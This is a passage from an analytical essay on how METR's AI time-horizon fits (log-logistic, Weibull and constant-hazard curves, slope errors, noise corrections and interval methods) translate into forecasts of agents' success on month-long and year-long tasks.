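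Agents have improved a good deal since March. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the usual 50% success rate, h is about 40 hours. This horizon doesn't determine the slope, so the table below uses both 0.6, the value for Opus 4.6, and 1, which is close to the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each Weibull curve has the same two horizons as the log-logistic curve above it.

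| Curve, h = 40 hours | Month (4.2 horizons) | Quarter (12.5 horizons) | Year (50 horizons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 30% | 18% | 8.7% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.49 | 25% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 19% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.82 | 11% | 0.4% | 4 in 100 million |
| Constant hazard | 5.5% | 0.017% | 1 in a quadrillion |

All five curves predict 50% success at a week, so results on week-long tasks cannot distinguish them. At a month, the highest prediction is between five and six times the lowest. This spread is much smaller than for Opus 4.6 because a month is four horizons for this model and 14 for Opus 4.6. The larger disagreement appears at a quarter, which is about as many horizons for this model as a month is for Opus 4.6.

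At both one month and one quarter, the Weibull curve with the shallow slope predicts more success than the log-logistic curve with β = 1, even though the log-logistic has the heavier tail. By a year, the log-logistic curve predicts more. When forecasting month-long work from a 40-hour horizon, the slope therefore matters more than the choice of curve family, which becomes important once the forecast reaches several months.

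Further progress would bring the predictions for month-long tasks closer together again. Cotra guessed in March that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. At h = 100 hours, success on month-long tasks would be 31% under a constant hazard, 37% on the log-logistic curve with β = 1 and 42% with β = 0.6. An evaluator would need a large set of month-long tasks to tell these predictions apart. On year-long tasks, the same three curves would give success rates of one in a million, 4.8% and 14%.

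### Matching the curves at 80%

So far the curves have had the same 50% horizon. This is a convention, and there is a reasonable case for matching them at the 80% horizon instead. A strong agent's 80% horizon is well within the range of measured tasks, but few of those tasks are as long as its 50% horizon. People who intend to rely on an agent also tend to care more about the task length at which it usually succeeds.

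The log-logistic and Weibull predictions stay the same because those curves already pass through both points, but the constant-hazard predictions drop sharply. If Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time at 1 hour 10 minutes and has a constant hazard, its 50% horizon must be 1.17/0.322, or 3.6 hours. Its predicted success then falls from 10% to 0.05% at a week, and from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 70 trillion at a month.

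The effect of this choice depends on β. At β = 1.22, the constant-hazard curve passes through both horizons, so either choice gives the same result. For the 40-hour model with β = 1, matching at 80% reduces the constant-hazard prediction for a month from 5.5% to 2.4%. With β = 0.6, matching at 80% reduces that prediction to 0.008%.

Neither constant-hazard curve describes Opus 4.6 well, even at the task lengths METR tested. The curve matched at 50% gives 94% success on 70-minute tasks, where METR's fit gives 80%. The curve matched at 80% gives 10% success on 12-hour tasks, where METR's fit gives 50%. Each curve agrees with METR's fit only at the point where it was matched, so the choice of point can make a constant hazard look either merely pessimistic or absurd.

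Matching the curves at any point has another problem. The two horizons are themselves outputs of the log-logistic fit, so forcing another curve through them carries over any errors in that fit. It is fairer to fit each family's parameters to the original passes and fails. The comparison then uses every task, so it counts a curve's errors at all the task lengths in the data, not just at a few chosen ones.

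An invented example shows where such a fit might land. Suppose an agent attempts tasks of twelve lengths, doubling from about one minute to 32 hours, and succeeds at each length exactly as often as the log-logistic curve with h = 12 and β = 0.6 predicts. The constant-hazard curve that makes those results most probable has a horizon of about 10.5 hours and predicts about 7% success at a week and 0.002% at a month. This is much closer to the curve matched at 50% than to the one matched at 80%, whose 3.6-hour horizon would make the agent's successes on day-long tasks very improbable. METR's tasks are unevenly spread in length and carry different weights, so a constant-hazard fit to them could differ somewhat.

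METR has refitted the other families. Its review lists horizons for several curves after the correction for timing errors, along with the percentage effect of the correction. Undoing the correction, as for the 80% horizon above, recovers each curve's fit to the full results for Opus 4.6. The last two columns show the success rates those fits predict at a week and a month.

| Curve fitted to all the data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Week | Month |
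|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 33% | 17% |
| Log-logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 13 min | 1 h 17 min | 31% | 15% |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 21% | 8% |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 27% | 7% |

The refitted Weibull curve is only slightly lower than the one drawn through the log-logistic horizons, so the shortcut made little difference for this family. The fit in the third row keeps the power-law tail but gives every model the same slope, which raises β for Opus 4.6 to about 0.84 and makes its month-long prediction almost the same as the Weibull curve's. Replacing the power law or sharing the slope therefore cuts the 17% roughly in half, and METR found that the shared slope predicted left-out tasks best. Together, these fits suggest a month-long success rate between 7% and 17% for Opus 4.6, before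 allowing for uncertainty in the horizon itself.

### When the power law is the pessimistic curve

Heavy-tailed curves predict more success than a constant hazard does only on tasks longer than the horizon. On shorter tasks, the log-logistic curves fitted to most agents predict less.

When β = 1, the log-logistic curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + r), and a constant hazard gives 1/2^r. The two are equal at r = 0 and r = 1. Because 2^r curves upward, it is less than 1 + r between those points and greater afterward. A constant hazard therefore gives a higher success rate on every task shorter than the horizon and a lower one on every longer task. At a quarter of the horizon, for example, it gives 84%, compared with 80% for the log-logistic curve. When β is below 1, the log-logistic curve is even lower on short tasks.

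This reverses the usual ranking when the question is how good an agent must become. For a success rate p on tasks of length t, the required 50% horizon is

h = t · ln 0.5 / ln p under a constant hazard,

h = t · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) on the log-logistic curve.

The following table applies these formulas to a month of 167 hours.

| Success wanted on month-long tasks | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
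|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 h | 19 h | 4 h |
| 20% | 72 h | 42 h | 17 h |
| 50% | 167 h | 167 h | 167 h |
| 80% | 520 h | 670 h | 1,700 h |
| 90% | 1,100 h | 1,500 h | 6,500 h |

If occasional success on a month-long task is enough, the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 requires a much shorter horizon than a constant hazard does. For 80% success, it requires a horizon of about ten working months, more than three times as long as a constant hazard requires. For 90%, it requires over three working years. With a shallow slope, an agent starts to complete some long tasks early but takes a long time to become dependable at them.

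The reversal depends on the slope. At 80% success, the two families require the same horizon when β = 1.22, and the log-logistic curve requires a shorter one when the slope is steeper. The slope calculated above for Opus 4.6 and the 0.84 from the shared-slope fit are both far below 1.22.

The constant-hazard curve is more reassuring than the power law for someone worried that an agent might occasionally carry out a month-long harmful project. It is also more encouraging for someone who wants an agent to replace a month of an engineer's work with few failures. Anyone who uses the power law to assess the risk should also use it to judge whether the agent can replace the engineer.

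### The difference in doublings and months

The ratio of 2,600 between the two success rates represents less progress than it might seem to, because horizons grow exponentially and, under a constant hazard, a longer horizon raises a tiny success rate very quickly. To reach the 17% that the log-logistic curve gives Opus 4.6 at a month, a constant-hazard agent would need a horizon of about 65 hours instead of 12, which is 2.4 doublings.

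Faisal gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, so 2.4 doublings would take about nine months. If the rate and β stay the same, the waiting times for month-long tasks, starting from the 40-hour model, are as follows.

| Success wanted on month-long tasks | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | under 1 month | already reached |
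| 50% | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 19 months | 26 months |

The choice of curve family and slope moves the date for 80% success by about six months, or 1.7 doublings. A constant hazard and the log-logistic curve with β = 1 give dates only about five weeks apart. With the 207-day doubling time of Kwa and colleagues, the six-month difference would be nearly twelve months.

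The 50% row, counted from November 2026, gives a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, although they added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. The choice of curve family does not affect the 50% date, because every family agrees at the 50% horizon, but it does affect the dates for other success rates.

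The assumption of a stable β has some support. If β had been rising, 80% horizons would have grown faster than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues measured doubling times of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons, a difference well within the margin of error, so the average slope hardly changed over those years. However, the models they measured had horizons of under two hours, and the slope may be different for agents that can do a week's work.

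The assumption that METR's trend applies to ordinary work is much shakier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating to 1 September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Depending on β, the 40-hour model in the tables above would have an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, still 20 to 50 times OpenAI's figure.

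That gap equals four to six doublings, while the curves differ by 1.7 doublings at 80% reliability. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolations predict, so converting those doublings into months at 3.6 months each would be a mistake. For a company deciding when to give an agent month-long projects of its own, the kind of work could easily matter more than whether the curve has a power-law tail.

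## What sets the fitted slope and how errors carry into long-task predictions

METR's headline result for an agent is its 50% horizon, and the slope β gets much less attention. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) called the 80% horizon, from which readers can work out the slope, "kind of an afterthought". An error in β matters little for tasks near the 50% horizon, but β is also the exponent of the power-law tail, so the effect of the error grows with task length.

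If r is the task's length in horizons, the fitted line is logit S = −β ln r. Small errors in h and β change the prediction by

change in logit S ≈ β · (fractional error in h − ln r · fractional error in β).

For a task 2.7 times as long as the horizon, ln r is 1, and a 10% error in the slope matters as much as a 10% error in the horizon. A month-long task is 13.9 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so ln r is 2.6, and the same slope error matters as much as a 26% error in the horizon. For a year-long task, it matters as much as a 51% error in the horizon.

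### Published slopes

Hilton's table in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* covers 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with slopes from 0.71 to 1.13 and an average of 0.86. GPT-2, which could do almost nothing on these tasks, and o1, which was among the strongest models, have the two lowest slopes, so the slope did not simply rise or fall with ability. The engineers who timed METR's tasks have a slope of 0.56, shallower than any model's.

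Zhao refitted METR's data for newer models and published 1/β for each. The table converts these figures to β. Its last column shows the success rate that each TH1.1 fit predicts for a month-long task.

| Model | β on TH1.0 | β on TH1.1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 3 h 8 min | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 4 h 1 min | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4 h 54 min | 5.6% |
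| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 | 5 h 36 min | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.69 | 7 h 45 min | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.61 | 11 h 4 min | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.67 | 17 h 9 min | 18% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 but a slightly lower prediction for a month, because its slope is steeper.

The slope depends on the test as well as the agent. For the same model, GPT-5, the slope fell from 1.11 to 0.79 between the two suites, while the horizon doubled from about two hours to four. Together these changes raise its predicted success on month-long tasks from 0.7% to 4.9%.

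The three models with the longest horizons also have the shallowest slopes. The strongest agents may lose reliability more gradually as tasks get longer, but the pattern could also come from the suite. TH1.1 has few tasks that are too long for these agents, so their failures on easy tasks have more influence on the fit. The explanation matters because a steeper slope would lower predictions for long tasks. With a slope of 0.8 and the same horizon, the table's prediction for Opus 4.6 would be 10% instead of 16%.

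### Failures on very easy tasks

A logistic fit maximises the probability of the observed results, so surprising failures strongly influence it. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and we want to know whether its slope is 0.6 or 1. On one-minute tasks, the shallow curve (slope 0.6) predicts a 1.9% failure rate and the steep curve (slope 1) predicts 0.14%, so a failure is 14 times more probable under the shallow curve. A failure on a 24-hour task is only 1.1 times more probable under the steep curve. It would take about 26 such failures to cancel out one failure on a one-minute task.

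Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. To test how much these failures affect the fitted curve, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

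The horizon fell because the fitted curve is steeper without the failures on short tasks, with a β of about 0.95. The new curve crosses the published one at around five and a half hours. It is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. On month-long tasks, it predicts a success rate of 5 to 6%, compared with 17% for the published fit. If the agent had never failed a short task, its predicted success rate on month-long tasks would therefore be only about a third as high.

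This experiment shows that the published prediction for month-long tasks depends partly on results from tasks that take a few minutes. The causes of failure on those short tasks may have little to do with the difficulty of a month's work. The failures really happened, though, so the experiment doesn't correct the published prediction. Among the models METR tested this way, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

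A milder remedy is METR's reliability ceiling, which caps predicted success at 99.5%. METR chose this number in light of research showing that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. The ceiling limits how unlikely any failure can be under the fitted curve, but it raises the slope for Opus 4.6 only from about 0.6 to 0.65. Opus 4.6 presumably fails short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, so much of the distortion remains.

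METR also tried fits that minimise squared errors, which reduces the influence of surprising failures. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. If one fit changed both of Opus 4.6's horizons by these maximum amounts, the slope would be 1.15 and the predicted success on month-long tasks would be about 3%.

### The regularisation mistake

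Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also contained a mistake that made the slopes too shallow. The code subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it was maximising. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop noisy estimates from becoming extreme. This one pulled each slope towards zero, the value at which task length would have no effect on success.

Flattening the fitted line pivots it around the middle of the data. This makes the 50% horizon longer for a strong agent, whose 50% point lies among the longer tasks, and shorter for a weak agent. METR found that removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones. The published figures for Opus 4.6 used here come from the corrected fit. Hilton ran the code before the correction, so the slopes in that table are probably a little too low.

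### Errors in task lengths

The task lengths are uncertain. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks, and compared experts' estimates with later timings. It found that about 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

Random errors in the labelled task lengths make the fitted slope shallower. Very long tasks are rare in the suite, so the tasks labelled as 16 hours probably include more overestimated shorter tasks than underestimated longer ones. Agents therefore succeed on this group more often than they would on tasks that truly take 16 hours. At the other end, some tasks labelled as two minutes actually take ten, and agents fail those more often. As a result, success falls less between the two groups than it would if the labels were correct.

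For an ordinary straight-line regression, there is a simple formula for the size of this effect. Random errors multiply the slope by

V/(V + v),

where V is the variance of the true log lengths and v is the variance of the errors. A logistic fit behaves in roughly the same way. For experts' estimates, METR's figures imply that v is about 1.1 in natural-log units. If the true lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, V would be 4.7 and the regression would find 81% of the true slope. If they ran only from one hour to 30 hours, V would be just under 1 and the regression would find 47%. Fitting the slope only to long tasks would avoid the influence of trivial failures, but it would make the errors in length much more damaging.

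METR could not remove these errors, so it estimated their effect by adding more, a method called simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). At each of several noise levels, it added random errors to the task lengths in 200 copies of the data and refitted the curve to each copy. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. With this correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. These two horizons imply a slope of 0.77, which gives a predicted success rate of 8% on month-long tasks.

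This estimate is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

According to Zhao, SIMEX might correct too much because it assumes that each label equals the true length plus a random error. Suppose instead that an expert sorts tasks into broad categories and labels every task in one of them "eight hours", while their true lengths scatter around eight. The labels are then right on average, and in a straight-line regression this kind of error, called Berkson error, doesn't flatten the slope. Adding noise to such labels still changes the fit, so SIMEX corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. In Zhao's worked example, which concerns a statistic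 from repeated runs, the correction was 5.5% too large at the noise level of single timings and 9.9% too large at that of expert estimates. METR's data could contain both kinds of error.

Which slope to use also depends on the source of the estimate that a new task will take a month. If the estimate is an expert's guess, with errors like those in METR's estimates, the flattened slope is arguably the better choice because it already allows for such errors. If the estimate comes from the recorded times of several people who have done similar work, the corrected slope is more appropriate.

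Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also flattens the average curve. This flattening needs no correction, because S(t) is meant to be an average. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) models these differences separately and finds that they change the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A forecast for a task of typical difficulty therefore needs a steeper curve than a forecast of the average success rate.

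In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler looks at other errors in the human times, including a possible systematic error that makes every task look too long or too short by the same factor. Such an error would change h but not β, because it would move every point the same distance along the logarithmic axis. With β held at 0.6, the 2.3-fold shift in horizons described earlier would change Opus 4.6's predicted success rate on month-long tasks from 17% to 11% or 25%, depending on the direction of the shift.

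Counting the engineers' failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would raise the predicted success rate on month-long tasks to between 19% and 21% if the slope stayed the same. But people fail long tasks more often, so including the failures probably lengthens long tasks more than short ones, which would reduce the slope. For example, if true length grows as the 1.1th power of measured length, the true β is the fitted β divided by 1.1.

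METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average engineer. This would be another source of stretching, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test for it. The bias could change the doubling time of horizons as well as the slope.

### From each fit to a month

METR arrived at the shared-slope fit while working on the regularisation mistake. Pulling slopes towards their average seemed sensible, whereas there was no good reason to pull them towards zero. The more strongly METR pulled slopes towards their average, the better the fits predicted left-out tasks, so it ended up using a single slope for all models.

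The table gives the predictions from METR's fits to the Opus 4.6 results. The horizons for the ceiling, private-task and shared-slope fits come from the same back-calculation as before.

| Fit to Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.6 | 17% |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 13 min | 1 h 17 min | 0.65 | 15% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 12 min | 51 min | 0.65 | 11% |
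| One slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.84 | 8% |
| Corrected for errors in length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.77 | 8% |
| No failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 0.95 | 5–6% |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in length | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.84 | 5% |

Each of these variants lowers the published prediction, and the largest reduction is by a factor of a little over three. The changes overlap, so their effects shouldn't be multiplied. When METR applied the noise correction to the shared-slope fit, both horizons fell by only 6%, and the predicted success rate on month-long tasks fell from 8% to 7%. The shared slope already removes much of the flattening specific to Opus 4.6, so the noise correction has less left to change.

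Of the variants, the shared slope has the best support, because it predicts left-out tasks accurately. The noise correction deals with a real problem but depends on a rough extrapolation. Restricting the fit to private tasks throws away valid results, since METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public ones. For Opus 4.6, a power-law forecast of about 8% success on month-long tasks is easier to defend than the 17% from the published fit. Adjusting the human times could raise the forecast again.

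### When one straight line is not enough

All these fits assume that the logit of success falls in a straight line as log task length increases. The flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian used instead is a spline, which consists of several smoothly joined pieces. In the simpler of their two models,

logit S(t) = α − β · f(log2 t),

where α measures an AI system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f can bend but can never fall, and it is the same for all 26 systems. Earlier attempts by METR with a separate spline for each system had not improved on the straight line, and sharing one spline gives it far more data.

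A straight line fitted across the whole range averages the flat stretch of f, between 2 and 30 minutes, with the steeper ones, so it can be too shallow for long tasks. The range from one second to 30 hours covers 16.7 doublings, and the flat stretch covers 3.9 of them. If difficulty rose steadily everywhere else, a line joining the two ends would be 77% as steep as the rising parts. A fitted slope of 0.6 would then correspond to 0.78 on tasks longer than 30 minutes, and Opus 4.6's predicted success rate on month-long tasks would be 11%.

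The actual effect on strong agents seems to be smaller. The spline models predicted better than a shared-slope straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures, but much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, close to the flat stretch. For the strongest systems, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide. Because the straight line had a shared slope, the result doesn't support the much shallower slope that METR's separate fit produces for Opus 4.6.

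A bend beyond the longest measured task would matter more. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to assume longer tasks will continue the same straight line. Suppose the published curve for Opus 4.6 is right up to 30 hours, where it gives a success rate of 37%. If difficulty stopped rising beyond that length, success would still be 37% at a month. If difficulty instead rose twice as fast with log length as before, success at a month would drop to 7%. Neither possibility would change the fit to TH1.1, so estimating that suite's slope more carefully can't show which is closer to the truth.

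### Calculating an interval

The published margin of error for a 50% horizon doesn't include the uncertainty in the slope. To get an interval for a long-task prediction, an evaluator needs to resample the results and keep both parameters from each fit:

1. Resample task families, tasks and attempts with replacement, as METR does, and recalculate the weights.
2. Fit the curve and save h and β as a pair.
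3. Use that pair to calculate 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) at the length of interest.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the predicted success rates.

Resampling whole task families accounts for agents' tendency to pass or fail similar tasks together. Repeated attempts at one task are also strongly correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

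Keeping h and β as a pair matters because their errors are related. Fits with a longer horizon tend to have a shallower slope, as in METR's experiment with short tasks. On tasks longer than the horizon, both raise predicted success, so the errors add up. On shorter tasks, the longer horizon raises predicted success but the shallower slope lowers it, which is one reason predictions there are more stable.

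An approximate formula separates the contributions:

Var(logit S) ≈ β² · Var(ln h) + (ln r)² · Var(β) − 2β · ln r · Cov(ln h, β).

When the covariance is negative and r is above 1, the last term increases the total. Cotra's 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 for ln h. If β has a standard deviation of 0.12 and a correlation of −0.7 with ln h (both numbers are invented), the 95% interval for the probability of success on a month-long task is roughly 5% to 42%. Ignoring the correlation would narrow the interval to 7% to 35%. The covariance term is the largest of the three in this example.

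We can put the two ends of Cotra's interval into the curves. With β fixed at 0.6, the log-logistic curve predicts a success rate of 11% to 36% on month-long tasks. Under a constant hazard, the same range of horizons gives 1 in 3 billion to 17%. The power law is far less sensitive to errors in the horizon, so a narrow interval from a log-logistic fit partly reflects the choice of curve and is not evidence that the choice is right.

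METR's resampling treats task lengths as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for horizons by 14%. That is small compared with the differences between fits in the table above, which resampling under a single model also leaves out. An evaluator could show those differences by repeating the resampling with several fits, such as METR's own and the shared-slope one, and reporting each interval separately.

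### Where human and AI curves cross

Small errors in a slope distort a result most when the calculation divides by the difference between two slopes. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) proposes a measure that requires this division. It is the task length at which an AI model stops being more reliable than METR's human testers, rather than the length at which the model's success falls to 50%. This length was about four and a half hours for GPT-5, 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million working years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

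The human and AI curves cross where their logits are equal:

ln t = (β_AI · ln h_AI − β_human · ln h_human)/(β_AI − β_human).

The 50% horizon was 98 minutes for the human testers and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. Their base-2 slopes were 0.38 and 0.40. The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the slopes, which is nearly zero. Changing the AI slope from 0.40 to 0.41, with the same horizon, reduces the crossing point by a factor of about a thousand. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross. At the crossing point of 444 billion minutes, both fitted curves give success rates of about 5 in a million, which nobody could distinguish from zero.

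The data don't support that much precision. A reader's comment on shash42's blog post *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope is also uncertain. The base-2 slope of 0.40 is equivalent to a β of 0.58, while Zhao's TH1.1 fit has a β of 0.80 with almost the same horizon. Using Zhao's fit in the formula, with the human curve unchanged, moves the crossing point to about 53 hours.

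The human curve is no more reliable. METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish the long tasks, and better-motivated people would presumably succeed at more of them. When the post assumed a human success rate of 50% at 16 hours instead of the fitted 22%, and kept the human curve's intercept unchanged, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. The post warned against taking the larger figure literally and called for better human data.

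Comparing success rates at a fixed task length avoids the division, so a change of 0.01 in a slope no longer changes the answer a thousandfold. The post estimates that METR's testers would succeed on about 3% of month-long tasks, which matches their curve if a month is 720 calendar hours. At 167 working hours, their curve gives 7% and the Opus 4.5 curve with a β of 0.58 gives 11%. The stronger human baseline raises the human figure to 30%. The comparison still depends on which human curve is right, and both curves extend well past the measured tasks.

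## What would make a power law true of real tasks

METR borrowed the log-logistic curve, which has a power-law tail, from exam scoring. A forecast for month-long work would be better supported if something about real tasks produced such a tail. Two mechanisms could do so, and in their simplest forms both give exactly the log-logistic curve with β = 1. In one, tasks of the same length differ in their risk of failure per hour. In the other, a longer task is more likely to contain an unusually hard part.

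### Tasks that differ in risk

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks have a higher hazard than others. If the hazard is λ per hour, the agent completes a t-hour task with probability e^(−λt). Suppose also that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, which has density h·e^(−hλ). Averaging over tasks gives

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · h·e^(−hλ) dλ = h ∫ e^(−(h + t)λ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

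where the integrals run from zero to infinity. Success falls exponentially with length at every level of risk, yet the average over all levels follows a power law.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon completes an average of 12/179, or 6.7%, of month-long (167-hour) tasks. The median task has a hazard of ln 2/12, or about 5.8% per hour, so the agent completes it with probability 2^(−167/12), which is 0.0065%, or about 1 in 15,000. A constant-hazard model predicts the same probability. The average is about a thousand times higher because a few of the tasks are very easy for the agent.

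Among tasks of the same length t, the agent's success rate on a task depends only on the task's rank by risk. If a share u of these tasks are riskier, the success rate is u^(t/h).

| Task's rank, h = 12 hours | 12 hours | Week | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than 99% of tasks | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Easier than 95% | 95% | 84% | 49% |
| Easier than 90% | 90% | 70% | 23% |
| Easier than 75% | 75% | 38% | 1.8% |
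| Median | 50% | 10% | 0.0065% |
| Average over all tasks | 50% | 23% | 6.7% |

Among month-long tasks, the easiest 5% account for 53% of all successes. A power law can therefore describe an agent's average success rate across tasks, while a constant hazard describes the same agent's success on a typical task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper that proposed the constant hazard. If some tasks are easier than others per unit of time, the average curve has a thicker tail than an exponential, even if the hazard is constant in every task. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) uses the same mathematics to explain why things that have already lasted a long time, such as books still in print, tend to last longer still. Fragile items disappear early, so the survivors are increasingly the robust ones, and the average hazard falls although no item becomes safer. In the example above,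 the average hazard is 1/(h + t) per hour, which falls from 8.3% at the start to 0.56% at 167 hours.

### How many very easy tasks the tail needs

An exponential distribution of hazards simplifies the algebra, but a power-law tail doesn't require one. On very long tasks of t hours, the agent succeeds mainly where the hazard is below about 1/t per hour, so the tail depends only on how many tasks have hazards close to zero. Ord worked out the case in which hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum K. The average success rate is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows, another power law with exponent 1.

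If the share of tasks with a hazard below λ shrinks in proportion to λ^β as λ approaches zero, the tail exponent is β. Halving λ then halves that share when β = 1, but leaves two-thirds of it when β = 0.6, which is about the slope of the published fit for Claude Opus 4.6. A shallower slope therefore requires a larger share of tasks with hazards near zero.

Ord also showed that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential tail if no task has a hazard below some minimum. Suppose that every task in the example carries an extra 1% hazard per hour from accidents unrelated to its difficulty, such as a crashed machine that the agent can't restart. Average success then falls from 6.7% to 1.3% on month-long tasks, and from 0.6% to about 1 in 80 billion on year-long tasks. The same accidents would reduce success on one-hour tasks by only about one percentage point, so an evaluator could easily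 overlook them when fitting the curve to short tasks.

The mixture also assumes that the hazard, or risk of failure per hour, has the same distribution at every task length. This may not hold, because month-long tasks are different tasks from hour-long ones. If the average hazard changes with task length t as t^c, and hazards at each length still follow an exponential distribution, the success curve is log-logistic with β = 1 + c. A slope of 0.6 could then mean that longer tasks are safer per hour, with a month-long task having about a third of the hourly risk of a 12-hour one.

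A power law could hold for the tasks in a test suite but not for tasks outside it. METR points out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most of the months-long work people do requires collaboration. If working with other people adds risks that short tasks don't have, a smaller share of month-long tasks will be nearly riskless than we would expect from the suite. To have even odds of finishing a month-long task, an agent needs a hazard below 0.42% per hour. Well-specified jobs with good automatic tests might have a hazard that low, because the agent can find and repair its own mistakes, but jobs that depend on a colleague's unstated preferences probably would not.

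### The hardest subtask

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives the same curve from a different starting point. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a particularly hard one. Hilton assumes that a task is as hard as its hardest subtask.

In this model, a task T gets n_T random numbers, which represent the difficulties of its subtasks. The agent, M, gets n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number is higher than the task's largest number. There are n_M + n_T numbers in all, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the largest belongs to the agent is therefore

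S = n_M/(n_M + n_T).

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because only the ranking counts. If the number of subtasks is proportional to task length, then n_T/n_M = t/h and the formula becomes 1/(1 + t/h). The idea comes from research on the board game Hex, in which an agent with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time.

The model predicts a slope of 1. Errors in the measured task lengths would explain why Hilton's fitted slopes are mostly a little lower. The model also predicts similar slopes for all agents on the same tasks, which is consistent with the success of METR's shared-slope fit but not with the slope of about 0.6 in the published fit for Opus 4.6.

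In the comments on the post, Ord liked the idea of random difficulties but thought it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. Ord suggested that a gauntlet would be more natural, in which the agent faces the subtasks one after another, with a different chance of passing each. The probability of success would then be the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n. If the chances are all equal, this gives Ord's constant hazard, and if one is much lower than the rest, the hardest subtask decides the outcome. Ord didn't know what curve the general case would produce.

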